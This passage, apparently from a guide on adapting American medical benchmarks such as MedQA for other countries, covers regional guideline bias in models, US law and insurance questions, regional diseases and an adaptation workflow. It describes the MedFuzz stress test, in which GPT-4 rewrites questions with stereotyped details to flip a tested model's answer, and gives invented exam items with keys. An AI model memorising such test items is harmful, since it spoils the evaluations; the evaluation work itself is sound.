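Models tend to follow American rules too, so a translated benchmark with American keys can count advice as correct even when it would be wrong where the models will be used. The largest test of this tendency is a November 2026 study by Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google, which used 82 topics that *BMJ Best Practice* covers in both an American and an international edition. One of Google's Gemini models compared the two editions and picked out differences such as those in diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs and dose limits. The researchers' software turned each difference into a patient story with two sets of marking criteria, one American and one international, giving 731 pairs.

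Seven Gemini models then wrote a treatment plan for each version, knowing which region it was for. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the plans on a four-point scale. The score is the percentage of plans that received the top grade, and the next table shows the averages. The paper reports the scores with the matching guideline and the differences between settings. The other scores were calculated from these by subtraction.

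| What the models had | American versions | International versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's story and region | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 |
| The same, with a web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| The same, with the matching edition of the guideline | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

The matching edition of the guideline raised the international score by 18.9 points and the American score by 13.2, narrowing the gap by 5.7 points. Most of the international gain came from having a guideline at all. A web search narrowed the gap by 4.6 points but left both scores far lower than the guideline did.

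When the researchers supplied the wrong region's edition, scores fell sharply on both versions. They also noticed that models could use local wording while following American criteria. A plan might mention Britain's National Health Service or its emergency number, 999, and still use an American threshold, so checking a model's answers for local wording alone can miss this.

The 11.1-point loss doesn't predict the loss on an ordinary test, because every scenario in the set is based on a disagreement between the two editions, and such questions are a minority in MedQA. The international editions draw on American guidelines as well as British, European and others, so they don't represent any one country. No specialist checked the scenarios one by one. The grader agreed with doctors on 89% of plans, but those plans came from a separate set of 200 American scenarios, not the regional set. Gemini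 models did all the writing, answering and grading. Because the *BMJ* material is under licence, other researchers can't rerun the test on the same scenarios.

In a smaller study of other companies' models, *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short cases about head and spine scans. For each case, an American society and a French, British, Canadian or European one gave conflicting advice about whether, when or how to scan. For a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols favour a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding, while French ones favour early MRI. Two neuroradiologists judged which advice each of the models' answers followed, and agreed on 93% of ratings.

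The researchers first gave the models only the case, without naming a country or a guideline. OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each gave the American answer in 27 of 30 cases. When the researchers asked in French, the models still did so in 24 to 26 cases.

The first result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. When guidelines conflict, a question in English that names no country has no single right answer, so a model has to assume which guideline applies. French is a better hint, though people also speak it in Canada and Senegal. The next part of the study provides stronger evidence because the researchers named the guideline to follow.

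| Correct answers out of 30 | American guideline named | Other guideline named | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, with its full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23 | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26 | 9 | 15 | 26 |

Without help, the models followed a named foreign guideline in only about a third of cases. Giving them the guideline's full text solved most of the problem. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 90% for all three models with the text, but its results give 86.7% for Mistral and exactly 90% for DeepSeek, counting American and other guidelines together. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the web-search and full-text tests on the companies' chat websites and the other tests through a programming interface.

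Bazerbachi and colleagues deliberately picked conflicts from a specialty with unusually many, and tested the three main models in the spring of 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Still, two studies with different models, graders and specialties found the same tendency, and in the later study it remained even though the models were given the patient's region.

If 9% of the keys in a translated test depend on the country, as in the audit's invented sample, and a model chooses the American option on 90% of those questions, they add 8.1 points to its score under the American keys. After re-keying, they can add at most 0.9 points, so the score falls by at least 7.2 points even though the model hasn't changed. This is a rough estimate, and the real fall is probably smaller because the 90% comes from cases chosen for their conflicts. But even a fall one-tenth as large would be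 more than half of the 1.3 points that separate the best 13 models on MedQA.

An evaluator should therefore name the country in the prompt or the vignette whenever the correct answer depends on it. Otherwise a wrong answer may mean only that the model assumed the patient was American. The evaluator should also supply the guideline if the test is meant to measure how well a model applies a text, which is relevant to a product that looks up guidelines, but not if it is meant to measure what the model already knows. The relevant section works better than the whole document. In the main test by Bergamaschi and colleagues, on 3,200 American scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.2% with an extract and 92.4% with the full text.

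Models are much worse at identifying the source of a recommendation than at recognizing the recommendation itself, so they can't be relied on to supply the citation for a new key. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 on conversations written around 32,155 recommendations from nine countries and regions and two international bodies. The models recognized 71% to 90% of the recommendations in these conversations, but GPT-5 gave the correct guideline title for only 30%, and the other seven for 13% or fewer. A clinician who re-keys a question should find the local guideline on the issuing body's website and record its title, date and exact wording.

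## Insurance, law and professional duties

Some USMLE questions ask who may consent to a treatment, whom the doctor may tell about it, or which insurance pays for it. A screening question can often be adapted for another country by changing only an age or the answer key. But a question about American insurance may have no equivalent there, and a question about consent can have the same answer for a different legal reason.

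### How much of the examination covers law and ethics

The topic shares below come from the USMLE programme's *Step 1 Exam Content*, *Step 2 CK Exam Content* and *Step 3 Exam Content*. The last column multiplies each share by the number of multiple-choice questions in that Step.

| Step | Topics | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Communication and interpersonal skills | 6–9% | 17–25 of 280 |
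| 2 | Legal and ethical issues, professionalism, systems-based practice, patient safety | 10–15% | 32–48 of 318 |
| 3 | Communication skills, ethics, patient safety | 7–9% | 29–37 of 412 |

Systems-based practice means knowing how hospitals, insurers and other parts of the health system work together. A second breakdown of Step 2, by skill, gives 5–7% to professionalism and another 5–7% to systems and safety.

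If MedQA's test set had the same mix, 82 to 150 of its 1,273 questions (6% to 12%) would fall under these headings. The number that depend on American law is probably much smaller. Questions about how to respond to a crying patient count as communication, and questions about how to prevent a mix-up of two drugs count as safety, but their answers vary little between countries. The examination also had fewer questions under these headings when the study sites wrote most of MedQA. ECFMG's *USMLE Step 1 and Step 2 CK Content Changes Scheduled for Mid-2020*, a notice from the body that certifies foreign medical graduates, announced an increase in both Steps from mid-2020, the year MedQA appeared. MedBullets, with questions from 2022 and 2023, may have a larger share.

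A question can also depend on American insurance without mentioning it. Step 3 candidates must imagine they belong to a group practice affiliated with several managed care organizations, insurers that control costs partly by contracting with particular doctors and hospitals. The programme intends the mix of patients to match US national health care databases.

### The rules a candidate has to know

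Medicare is the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. Part A pays mainly for hospital care, Part B for doctors and outpatient care, and Part D for prescription drugs. Medicaid insures people with low incomes. The federal government and the states share its cost, and each state sets its own eligibility rules within federal limits.

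The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) requires emergency departments to examine anyone who comes for treatment and to stabilize an emergency condition or arrange a suitable transfer, whether or not the patient can pay. It applies to hospitals that take Medicare, which nearly all do. A question on this rule might describe an uninsured woman in labour and offer "send her to the county hospital" as a wrong option. In a country where everyone has insurance, the correct answer would be the same, but the question would be easier because the wrong option is plainly implausible.

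The privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) generally prohibit doctors, hospitals and insurers from disclosing identifiable health information without the patient's authorization. Exceptions allow them to share it for treatment and payment, to report certain diseases to health authorities, and to respond to a serious and imminent threat to someone's safety.

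The duty to protect third parties comes from the courts. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many states have adopted some version of this duty, but in Texas a therapist may tell the police and has no duty to warn the intended victim.

Parents normally consent to a minor's treatment, but each state defines its own exceptions. Every state lets at least some minors consent to care for sexually transmitted infections. Many also let them consent to contraception, but Texas generally requires a parent's agreement. Federally funded family planning clinics in Texas were exempt until a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the state's requirement could apply to them too.

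When an adult can't make a medical decision, the doctor first looks for someone the patient appointed in advance. If there is no one, most states have a ranked list, typically the spouse, then adult children, parents, and siblings. Colorado has no ranking and expects the people close to the patient to agree on one of themselves. In England, a wife can't consent for her husband unless he or a court gave her that power, so the doctors decide in his best interests after consulting her. An American question whose correct answer is "the wife" would need a different answer in England, and perhaps a new option as well.

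### One answer key for fifty states

A national examination can't have a separate answer key for each state. Its writers can ask about federal law or a rule that nearly all states share, or they can write the options so that one is best under any state's law. For example, a therapist whose patient has threatened to kill his former partner can lawfully call the police both in California, where the therapist has to act, and in Texas, where the therapist is only allowed to.

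Study material often simplifies the law further. Students preparing for the USMLE commonly learn that a minor needs no parental consent for contraception, pregnancy care or treatment of a sexually transmitted infection. For contraception, this is true in most states but not all. Since MedQA consists mainly of practice questions, its answers to legal questions may be unreliable in parts of the United States, even before translation.

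The criteria for compulsory psychiatric admission also differ between the United States and Australia. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on Australian rules for psychologists and psychiatrists, notes that many American jurisdictions allow compulsory admission mainly because of an imminent risk of harm. Australia also considers the clinical assessment, the need for treatment and whether the patient's capacity to decide is impaired. An American vignette that describes only the danger can therefore leave out facts that an Australian psychiatrist would need.

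### A Medicare question translated for Japan

In an invented question, a 72-year-old woman whose only insurance is Medicare has surgery for a broken hip. After five days as an inpatient, she needs daily physiotherapy and nursing in a skilled nursing facility. Her daughter asks who will pay for the first two weeks. The options are Medicare Part A, Part B, Part D and Medicaid. The correct answer is Part A, which covers a limited stay in such a facility after at least three days as a hospital inpatient.

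A fluent Japanese version might call Medicare "the American public insurance for older people" and translate the rest word for word. A bilingual reviewer would find nothing to correct, but the question would still test knowledge of American insurance. A freer translation, "public health insurance for older people", would be worse because it sounds like Japan's own scheme for people aged 75 and over, which has no Part A and would not normally cover a woman of 72.

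The question can't be re-keyed because none of its four options pays for care in Japan. The patient, who has a broken hip, would probably go to a rehabilitation ward, and her ordinary public insurance would pay most of the bill. If she needed longer care, she could apply to her municipality for long-term care insurance, a separate scheme. A question about that application would need a new lead-in, options and key, so the evaluator should drop the original.

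The word "Medicare" is more misleading in Australia, where public insurance for the whole population has the same name. A reviewer there could read "she has Medicare" as a local detail and not notice the reference to the American program until the question mentions "Part A".

Insurance is easier to deal with when it is only background. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a set of health consultations, replaced an insurer's list of in-network providers with the municipal, employer and health insurance services that offer screening in Japan. The same method works for a vignette in which a pregnant woman has had no check-ups because she is uninsured. If the reason doesn't matter, the Japanese version can keep the missing check-ups and say that she didn't know she was pregnant.

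The correct clinical answer can also depend on insurance rules that the question doesn't mention. *Korean Medical Consultation With Open-Weight Large Language Models* says that treatment protocols in South Korea are closely tied to what the national insurance reimburses. Advice based on American or European guidelines may therefore be prohibited or uninsured there. A Korean clinician who rejects an American answer should note whether the reason is medical or financial, because a change in reimbursement can make the same answer acceptable later.

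### Contraception for a 15-year-old in England

Suppose a healthy 15-year-old girl asks her doctor for the contraceptive pill and doesn't want her parents to know. The options are to prescribe it and keep the visit confidential, prescribe it only with a parent's consent, prescribe it and inform her parents, or refuse because of her age. The first is correct under the rule American students learn.

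If "birth control pills" were changed to "the pill" and "mom" to "mum", the question would read as if an English doctor had written it. It would still rest on the American premise that contraception belongs to a category of care for which minors do not need a parent's consent.

English law has no such category and looks at the individual girl. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected a claim by Victoria Gillick, a mother who wanted to stop doctors from giving contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without a parent's consent. The judges held that a child under 16 can consent if she understands enough about the treatment. One of them, Lord Fraser, set out what the doctor should establish before prescribing contraception:

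- she understands the advice
- the doctor can't persuade her to tell her parents or to let the doctor tell them
- she is likely to have sex with or without contraception
- her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without it
- her best interests require the doctor to go ahead without her parents' consent

An English clinician will probably choose the same option as the American key, so the question passes the audit. But the vignette contains no evidence for most of these conditions. If the options included assessing the girl's understanding and encouraging her to talk to her parents, the English clinician would choose that first. The evaluator should therefore add that she can explain how the pill works and what its risks are, that she is already having sex and intends to continue, and that she still refuses to involve her parents after the doctor has suggested it. The key is then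 correct under the English conditions. Any explanation that comes with the question also needs rewriting, because it will probably cite American state law.

Small changes to the girl's age matter more in the English version. A 16-year-old can consent to treatment under a 1969 statute without this assessment. A 12-year-old is too young for English law to recognize any consent to sex, and the doctor would normally involve child protection services. An evaluator who varies the age in the question would therefore need to check each variant against English law.

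After these additions, the answer key is right in England and still wrong in most Texas clinics.

### A diagnosis that the family wants to withhold

The third question, also invented, describes an alert 70-year-old man whose scan and biopsy show pancreatic cancer. His son privately asks the doctor not to tell him. The answer choices are to tell the patient the diagnosis now, ask him how much he wants to know, meet the son first to agree on what to say, or tell the patient that his pancreas is inflamed. The correct choice in the American answer key is to ask the patient how much he wants to know. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, a doctor may not withhold such information without the patient's knowledge or consent, but the patient may choose not to hear it.

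The Japanese translation would look local, with no insurer, statute or agency for a text search to find. The answer is also harder to check than in the other two questions. Japanese law requires doctors to make an effort to explain care properly, but no statute settles what to do when a family objects. In 1995 Japan's Supreme Court cleared a doctor who had told a patient that she had gallstones when he suspected cancer. Japanese hospitals now tell most cancer patients their diagnosis, but families still often take part in the conversation from the start, so some Japanese doctors may prefer to meet the son first.

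One clinician's opinion is not enough, because NBME requires experts to agree on the best option. The evaluator could ask five Japanese clinicians to answer independently. If three choose the American answer and two choose the meeting with the son, the question has no agreed answer in Japan. As elsewhere in the audit, the clinicians should say what a good local doctor would do, not whether answers ought to vary between countries, a question on which opinion differs by country. In the survey by Bui and colleagues, 57% of American medical respondents favoured adapting answers to the setting, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany.

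Adding a sentence to the vignette can remove the disagreement. Suppose the man had said before the biopsy that he wanted to hear the result, whatever it was, before his family did. The physician then doesn't need to ask how much he wants to know, and telling him the diagnosis becomes the best option in both countries. The evaluator has to make the same change to the English version and update its answer key, or the two versions will no longer be comparable.

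### Model errors on local law in Japan and Korea

Licensing examinations outside the United States test how well models know other countries' rules, and the best evidence from the early models comes from Japan. In *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination*, Tanaka, Nakata and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the 262 questions without images from the 2023 examination. It passed, with 56 wrong answers. The researchers attributed 33 of these to gaps in medical knowledge and 17 (30%) to gaps in knowledge of Japanese law, government guidance and the health system. Fourteen of those 17 were on public health questions.

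The language of the questions doesn't explain those 17 errors well. GPT-4 translated the questions into English before answering, because this had improved scores in earlier trials, and the researchers attributed only one of the 56 errors to translation. The English versions still required knowledge of Japanese law, just as MedQA questions translated into Japanese can still require knowledge of American law.

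Kweon, Choi and colleagues (2024) found a similar share in South Korea using *KorMedMCQA*, a set of 7,469 questions from the national examinations for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists. Professionals from the four fields reviewed 200 questions that at least two of three leading models had got wrong. They attributed 34% of the errors to ignorance of Korean regulations and 36% to missing clinical knowledge. The review excluded questions that only one model missed, so 34% is not the share among all errors.

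The same researchers ranked models by their scores on the Korean questions and on MedQA. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 means identical order. MedQA's correlation with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was 0.93. They conclude that MedQA is a poor stand-in for a Korean test. This is right, but the correlation can't show how much of the difference in rankings comes from law, because the Korean set also differs from MedQA in language and in three of its four professions.

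A third study measures performance on legal questions directly. In *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the examination for practitioners of traditional Korean medicine. It scored 66% overall but only 40% on the 20 questions about public health and medical law, its worst subject. With so few questions, the 95% Wilson interval for that score runs from 22% to 61%, and the lower end is close to the 20% expected from guessing.

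These results are out of date for the strongest models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 Japanese examinations to GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without web search. The models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. They made 117 errors in total, and the reviewers sorted 78 of them into three patterns, none of which was local law: choosing too many options, misreading images and misjudging which action comes first. The reviewers left out the other 39 because the model gave no explanation or for some other reason. Even if all 39 concerned law, they would make up 1.2% of the answers, compared with 6.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. The 78 could also include a few legal errors, since the reviewers sorted by type of mistake and not by subject.

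Strong models therefore probably know much of the Japanese law tested in Japan's medical licensing examination, so keeping the American answer key in a translated test could lower their scores.

A model that knows a rule may also fail to use it in free conversation. Shen and colleagues asked 14 models 2,612 open questions and told them to respond "in the context of Australia". Nearly all the models still mentioned American institutions or services in some answers, such as an American suicide hotline. On 1,377 multiple-choice questions, 10 of the 14 scored slightly higher when the prompt did not mention Australia, and the average difference was 0.8 percentage points. A difference this small could be noise, though Shen and colleagues take it as a sign that the Australian context makes the task harder. The questions and answer keys were the same with both prompts, so either most of the answers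 don't depend on the country or the models made little use of the instruction. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. A fair question has to name the country, but these results suggest that naming it won't give a small model knowledge of that country's law.

### Whether to drop, rewrite or keep legal questions

If the score is supposed to measure how well a model would serve doctors or patients in the target country, American legal questions need to be rewritten or removed. Rewriting is worthwhile when the same problem arises locally and local law or practice gives one best answer, as with the 15-year-old in England. The Medicare question has to be removed, as does any question on which local clinicians can't agree even after a rewrite.

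Removing the American legal questions also removes a test of legal knowledge, and doctors in every country need some. Healthcare law is one of the three subjects in the Korean doctors' examination, for example. An evaluator who removes 30 American legal questions can replace them with 30 from the target country's own licensing examination, if its terms allow reuse. The replacements have no American originals, so their score should be reported separately.

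Keeping the American questions makes sense when the evaluation only compares languages, as Molavi and colleagues did with English and Swedish. They needed translated questions because almost all existing Swedish medical tests lack English counterparts, so a lower score on those tests could also reflect harder questions or different topics. A Medicare question works as well as any other for this comparison because it measures whether a model that knows the rule in English can still apply it in Swedish. Removing it would only make the sample smaller.

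Even then, legal questions can distort the comparison if they don't name the country. A model may reasonably apply American law to a question in English and Swedish law to the same question in Swedish, and the resulting drop in accuracy would look like a loss of language ability. Suppose 100 of the 1,179 Swedish MedQA questions depended on American law, and accuracy on those fell by 20 points for this reason (invented figures). The overall score would fall by 1.7 points with no loss of language ability. Adding "in the United States" to the vignette in both languages prevents this. It also shows anyone who reuses the Swedish questions which country's law the answer key follows.

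## Regional diseases and descriptions of patients

A place name in a vignette can be evidence for the diagnosis. Some infections are common in one part of the United States and rare elsewhere, and American students learn the place along with the symptoms. A localizer who replaces an American town with a local one may make the question read more naturally but remove the fact that made the keyed answer correct.

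### Places that point to a disease

American medical students learn early to associate three regions with particular infections. The Ohio and Mississippi valleys point to histoplasmosis, a lung infection caused by a fungus that grows in soil containing bird or bat droppings. The Southwest, especially Arizona, points to coccidioidomycosis (valley fever), which is caused by another soil fungus. A hike in the Northeast points to Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks.

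Valley fever, histoplasmosis and Lyme disease differ in how easily a question about them can be moved to another country. The valley fever fungus lives only in the Americas, so no European or Japanese town can replace Phoenix. People catch histoplasmosis in parts of Latin America, Africa and Asia, but hardly ever in northern Europe. Lyme disease is common in Sweden, so the Stockholm archipelago can replace Connecticut in a question that asks for the diagnosis. A question about what happens without treatment needs more care, because European ticks carry additional species of the bacterium, and the infection there affects the nerves more often and the joints less often than in America.

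### Moving a patient from Ohio to Manila

Bayes' rule shows how much the place can matter. For two competing diseases it is

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

The odds of one disease rather than another, before considering the findings, depend on how common each is among similar patients in that place. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the findings occur with the first disease than with the second.

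Suppose a question describes a man who has had a cough, fever and weight loss for two months, and whose X-ray shows damage at the top of his lungs. The answer options include histoplasmosis and tuberculosis. For illustration, assume these findings are twice as likely with tuberculosis as with histoplasmosis, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/2 for histoplasmosis.

| | Southern Ohio | Manila |
|---|---|---|
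| Histoplasmosis to tuberculosis, before the findings | 10 to 1 | 1 to 50 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Histoplasmosis to tuberculosis, after the findings | 5 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Chance of histoplasmosis, if he has one of the two | 83% | 1% |

Replacing "Ohio" with "Manila" changes the correct answer from histoplasmosis to tuberculosis, even though the symptoms, X-ray and options stay the same. The original answer key is then wrong.

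Histoplasmosis would remain the answer in Manila only if the findings favoured it by more than 50 to 1. A biopsy that shows the fungus might favour it by 1,000 to 1. The biopsy and the other findings together would then favour it by 500 to 1, leaving histoplasmosis ahead by 10 to 1. But the question would then test whether a model can interpret a biopsy rather than whether it knows where the fungus lives.

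The calculation also leaves out every other disease. In Stockholm both infections are rare, and if the man is 65 and smokes, lung cancer may be more likely than either. The clinician therefore has to compare all the options again, not just the two that the place name affects most.

### Ethnicity, immigration and travel

Question writers use a patient's origins in the same way. Cerdeña, Jaswaney and Plaisime (2021), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Immigration Status in a Medical Licensing Educational Resource*, read all 3,537 questions in a popular commercial question bank for Step 2. They found that 123 (3.5%) mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or immigration status in the question or its answer explanation. The description pointed to the correct answer in 55 of these and to a wrong answer in 15. It had no clear purpose in another 22, of which 16 described white patients.

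In one question, the clue to tuberculosis is that the patient used to live in Southeast Asia. In another, a pregnant woman who immigrated six years ago lacks immunity to measles, mumps and rubella. In a third, the description of a Black patient with a cough is misleading. His doctors suspect sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease more common in Black Americans. They give him steroids, which make his histoplasmosis worse.

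The 3.5% figure comes from UWorld, a question bank that is not among MedQA's three listed sources, so it is not an estimate for MedQA. Cerdeña and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found race or ethnicity in 20.6% of UWorld's Step 1 questions. Their own 3.5% leaves out patients described only as living in Ohio or having been on holiday abroad.

Many of these clues make sense only to a doctor in the United States. Of the 17 cases in which immigration was a clue to a disease, 7 listed several regions where the disease is found, such as "Latin America, Africa, or Asia". Coming from Asia can't be a clue in a version set in Delhi, because the patient already lives there and tuberculosis is a strong candidate from the start. A version for Sweden can keep the clue if the patient moved there from Vietnam.

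The correct answer can differ between countries even when the vignette names no place, because American readers assume an American patient. Suppose a healthy 30-year-old has a first seizure, and a scan shows a few small calcified spots in his brain. An American question would probably mention that he grew up in rural Mexico, to suggest an infection with pork tapeworm larvae. A doctor in rural Mexico would think of the tapeworm without that hint. If an American question omits the hint and its key gives a different answer, that answer may be wrong in Mexico.

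Ancestry works in a similar way for inherited diseases. An American vignette about sickle cell disease may call the child African American. In Nigeria this description would sound odd, and a doctor there wouldn't need it. Deleting it from a Japanese version would leave a child with a disease almost unknown in families of Japanese descent.

### NBME's rules and the MedFuzz test

NBME rules allow question writers to mention patient characteristics such as age, sex, disability, native language, country of origin and occupation if the detail is clinically relevant or helps to make a wrong option plausible. The American Board of Radiology (ABR) quotes these rules in its *Guidelines for sex and gender term usage* (2025). According to *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), a description may draw attention to a wrong option by giving real medical evidence for it, but it must not rely on a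 stereotype or an unfounded belief about a group. The examination programme also treats race as a social construct with no link to biology or susceptibility to disease, according to a USMLE statement (2019).

These rules don't make the descriptions neutral between countries. NBME's *Impact Report August 2021* (2021) says an advisory panel wants the patients in the examination to reflect the people examinees care for, which in practice means patients in America.

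MedQA consists mainly of practice questions, and the study sites don't have to follow the NBME's rules, so Ness and colleagues' assumption that the rules carry over to MedQA is doubtful. Practice questions from UWorld were still using race as a clue in 2020.

One experiment tested how models answer when the question-writing rules are deliberately broken. GPT-4 rewrote 1,181 MedQA questions, adding details that appeal to stereotypes but should not change the correct answer. If the model under test still answered correctly, GPT-4 used that model's reasoning to try again, up to five times. In one example, a 6-year-old African American boy has bone pain, anaemia and curved red blood cells, and the correct answer is sickle cell disease. After GPT-4 added that the family was poor, trusted herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited variant, is more common, the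 model under test changed its answer to haemoglobin C.

Accuracy fell with each round, but by less each time. After five rounds, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still close to the average human score of 76.6%. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 10–20% of the explanations for a changed answer included none of the added details, so evaluators can't rely on a model's explanation to tell whether a description influenced its answer.

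Some of the fall in accuracy would have happened even with harmless rewrites, because a single wrong answer counts as a failure. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time would get five harmless rewrites all right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The researchers compared the attacks with neutral rewrites of similar length for only a handful of cases. For the boy with sickle cell disease, none of 30 neutral rewrites had as large an effect as the attack, but the results for the other cases were less clear.

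The example also mixes stereotypes with evidence. The mention of herbal remedies is not evidence about the boy's haemoglobin, but his family's region does make haemoglobin C more likely, as Ness and colleagues acknowledge. The answer stays the same because the curved cells are much stronger evidence. A localizer who changes a patient's home town to add local colour may accidentally add evidence of this kind, and some vignettes have no finding strong enough to outweigh it.

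### Tropical diseases moved to San Francisco

Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, changed the patient's location directly. They used 52 short cases from *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), whose writers had looked up where each disease is common and placed the patient there. Google's Gemini Ultra had to name the most likely disease without any answer options.

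| What the model knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symptoms, location, risk factors, age and sex | 61.5% |
| Symptoms only | 46.8% |
| Symptoms, age and sex | 44.9% |
| Everything except the symptoms specific to the disease | 44.5% |

Location and risk factors together therefore accounted for about 15 percentage points, or eight of the 52 cases, while age and sex added nothing. Seven human experts also rated symptoms as the most helpful information, followed by risk factors and then location.

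The researchers then moved every patient to San Francisco and kept the original diagnosis as the correct answer. Accuracy generally fell, but it fell least when the model also had all the symptoms and risk factors. Changing the patient's race or gender made no significant difference.

The fall doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly. One patient is a 28-year-old man from the Uige province of Angola with fever, headaches, a rash, confusion and daytime sleepiness. The correct answer is sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread in Africa. If the same man lives in San Francisco and the case mentions no travel, another disease is much more likely, but a model that chooses that disease is marked wrong. The experiment therefore reproduces the error in the Manila example.

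The later article *Benchmarking LLMs for global health* (Asiedu, 2025) reports results for Gemini 1.5. When the location in the questions changed, performance declined less for some diseases, such as rabies, than for others. Bayes' rule predicts this because rabies has distinctive symptoms and usually follows an animal bite, so the diagnosis depends less on location.

Gemini Ultra's accuracy also dropped, from 61.5% to 46.0%, when a researcher translated the 52 original cases into French. Both Gemini models are old, and the strongest models of 2026 may lose much less accuracy when the place or language changes.

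### Questions written in Africa

*AfriMed-QA* collects new questions, which avoids the problem of relocating patients in existing ones. Its contributors had to use African sources and could not use USMLE practice questions. The paper also compares more than two dozen models on MedQA and on questions from African medical schools, and all but eight scored lower on the African questions.

| Model | MedQA | African expert questions | Difference in points |
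|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% | −8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% | −5.6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 80.7% | 76.3% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 75.7% | −4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 56.3% | −1.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 59.6% | 60.4% | +0.7 |

The models may have scored lower on the African questions for reasons other than knowing less about African medicine. Most of the African questions have five options and MedQA's have four, although the lower odds of guessing correctly explain less than one point of GPT-4o's drop in score. The models may also have seen MedQA in training, and the two sets have a different mix of specialties.

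Two other results count against a simple regional explanation. Models did better on questions that mention an African place than on the expert questions, a result the researchers call counter-intuitive. Trainees wrote most of the questions with place names, so these may be easier. The place name may also reveal the answer. One sample question asks which disease "prevalent in Africa" people catch from tsetse flies, and the correct option is "African trypanosomiasis". Clinicians rated GPT-4o's answers for correctness on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.72 overall and 4.76 on questions they thought required at least some African expertise.

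Comparing African countries is just as difficult. GPT-4o scored 87% on the questions from Kenya and 70% on those from South Africa, but the 70% comes from only 54 questions, all on paediatrics, and has a 95% Wilson interval of 57% to 81%. The models compared date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The set is still a useful source of questions about diseases and patients that the USMLE rarely covers.

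### Telling a clue from scenery

A clue is a detail that the answer depends on, and scenery is detail that can change without affecting the answer. The clinician can usually tell them apart by deleting the detail and answering the question again for a patient in the target country. If the best option changes or becomes uncertain, the detail is a clue. Cancun is scenery in MedQA's question about painful urination because the answer is the same without it. Several details may suggest the same diagnosis, such as a home in Ohio and a weekend spent cleaning a chicken coop. If the clinician deletes only one, the other may be enough to keep the answer the same, so both can look like scenery. The clinician should therefore also delete them all together.

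The next table applies this to a version for Sweden. The examples are invented.

| Detail | Role | Swedish version |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher from Chicago has a heart attack | Scenery | Any Swedish town |
| A hiker in Connecticut has the Lyme rash | Clue | The Stockholm archipelago |
| A man from Ohio has histoplasmosis | Clue | He lived in Ohio until last month |
| A woman in Phoenix has valley fever | Clue | She has just returned from a trip to Phoenix |
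| A man from Vietnam has tuberculosis | Clue | He moved to Sweden from Vietnam |
| A Black patient with histoplasmosis seems to have sarcoidosis | Points to a wrong option | Keep it, or accept an easier question |

Adding a travel history makes many clues plausible outside the United States, but it also changes what the question tests. A Swedish doctor may treat one case of valley fever in a career, or none, but needs to recognize tick-borne encephalitis, a viral brain infection that people catch around Stockholm but not in the United States. American questions are unlikely to test that, even if their place names are carefully adapted.

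## Adapting questions to another country and checking the result

After the audit, the evaluator rewrites the questions that won't work in the target country. For each one, the evaluator states what it is meant to test, drafts changes from local sources, has a local specialist decide on them, and has other doctors review the result blind. The evaluator also records every change and sets a date for checking it again.

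### A heparin question adapted for Japan

In an invented American question, a woman with a mechanical mitral valve takes warfarin to prevent clots from forming on it. She has to stop the drug five days before bowel surgery. Test-takers must choose what she should take in the meantime, and the options are enoxaparin injections at home (marked as correct), aspirin, clopidogrel and nothing.

The evaluator first writes one sentence stating what the question tests, such as "a patient with a mechanical valve needs another anticoagulant while she is off warfarin". That is also true in Japan, so the question is worth adapting. If the question instead tested whether candidates know that enoxaparin lets her wait at home, the evaluator would drop it.

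A language model can then draft the changes. Japan has approved enoxaparin only for preventing clots after certain operations, which a quick check of the drug register would miss because the drug is on sale there. Japanese doctors instead bridge the gap with unfractionated heparin, an older form of the drug. *JHealthBench-L* makes the same substitution in a consultation about warfarin. Patients get unfractionated heparin through a drip, so the vignette now has to place the woman in hospital. The model should cite a source for each change, and a person has to open each source because models often get citations wrong.

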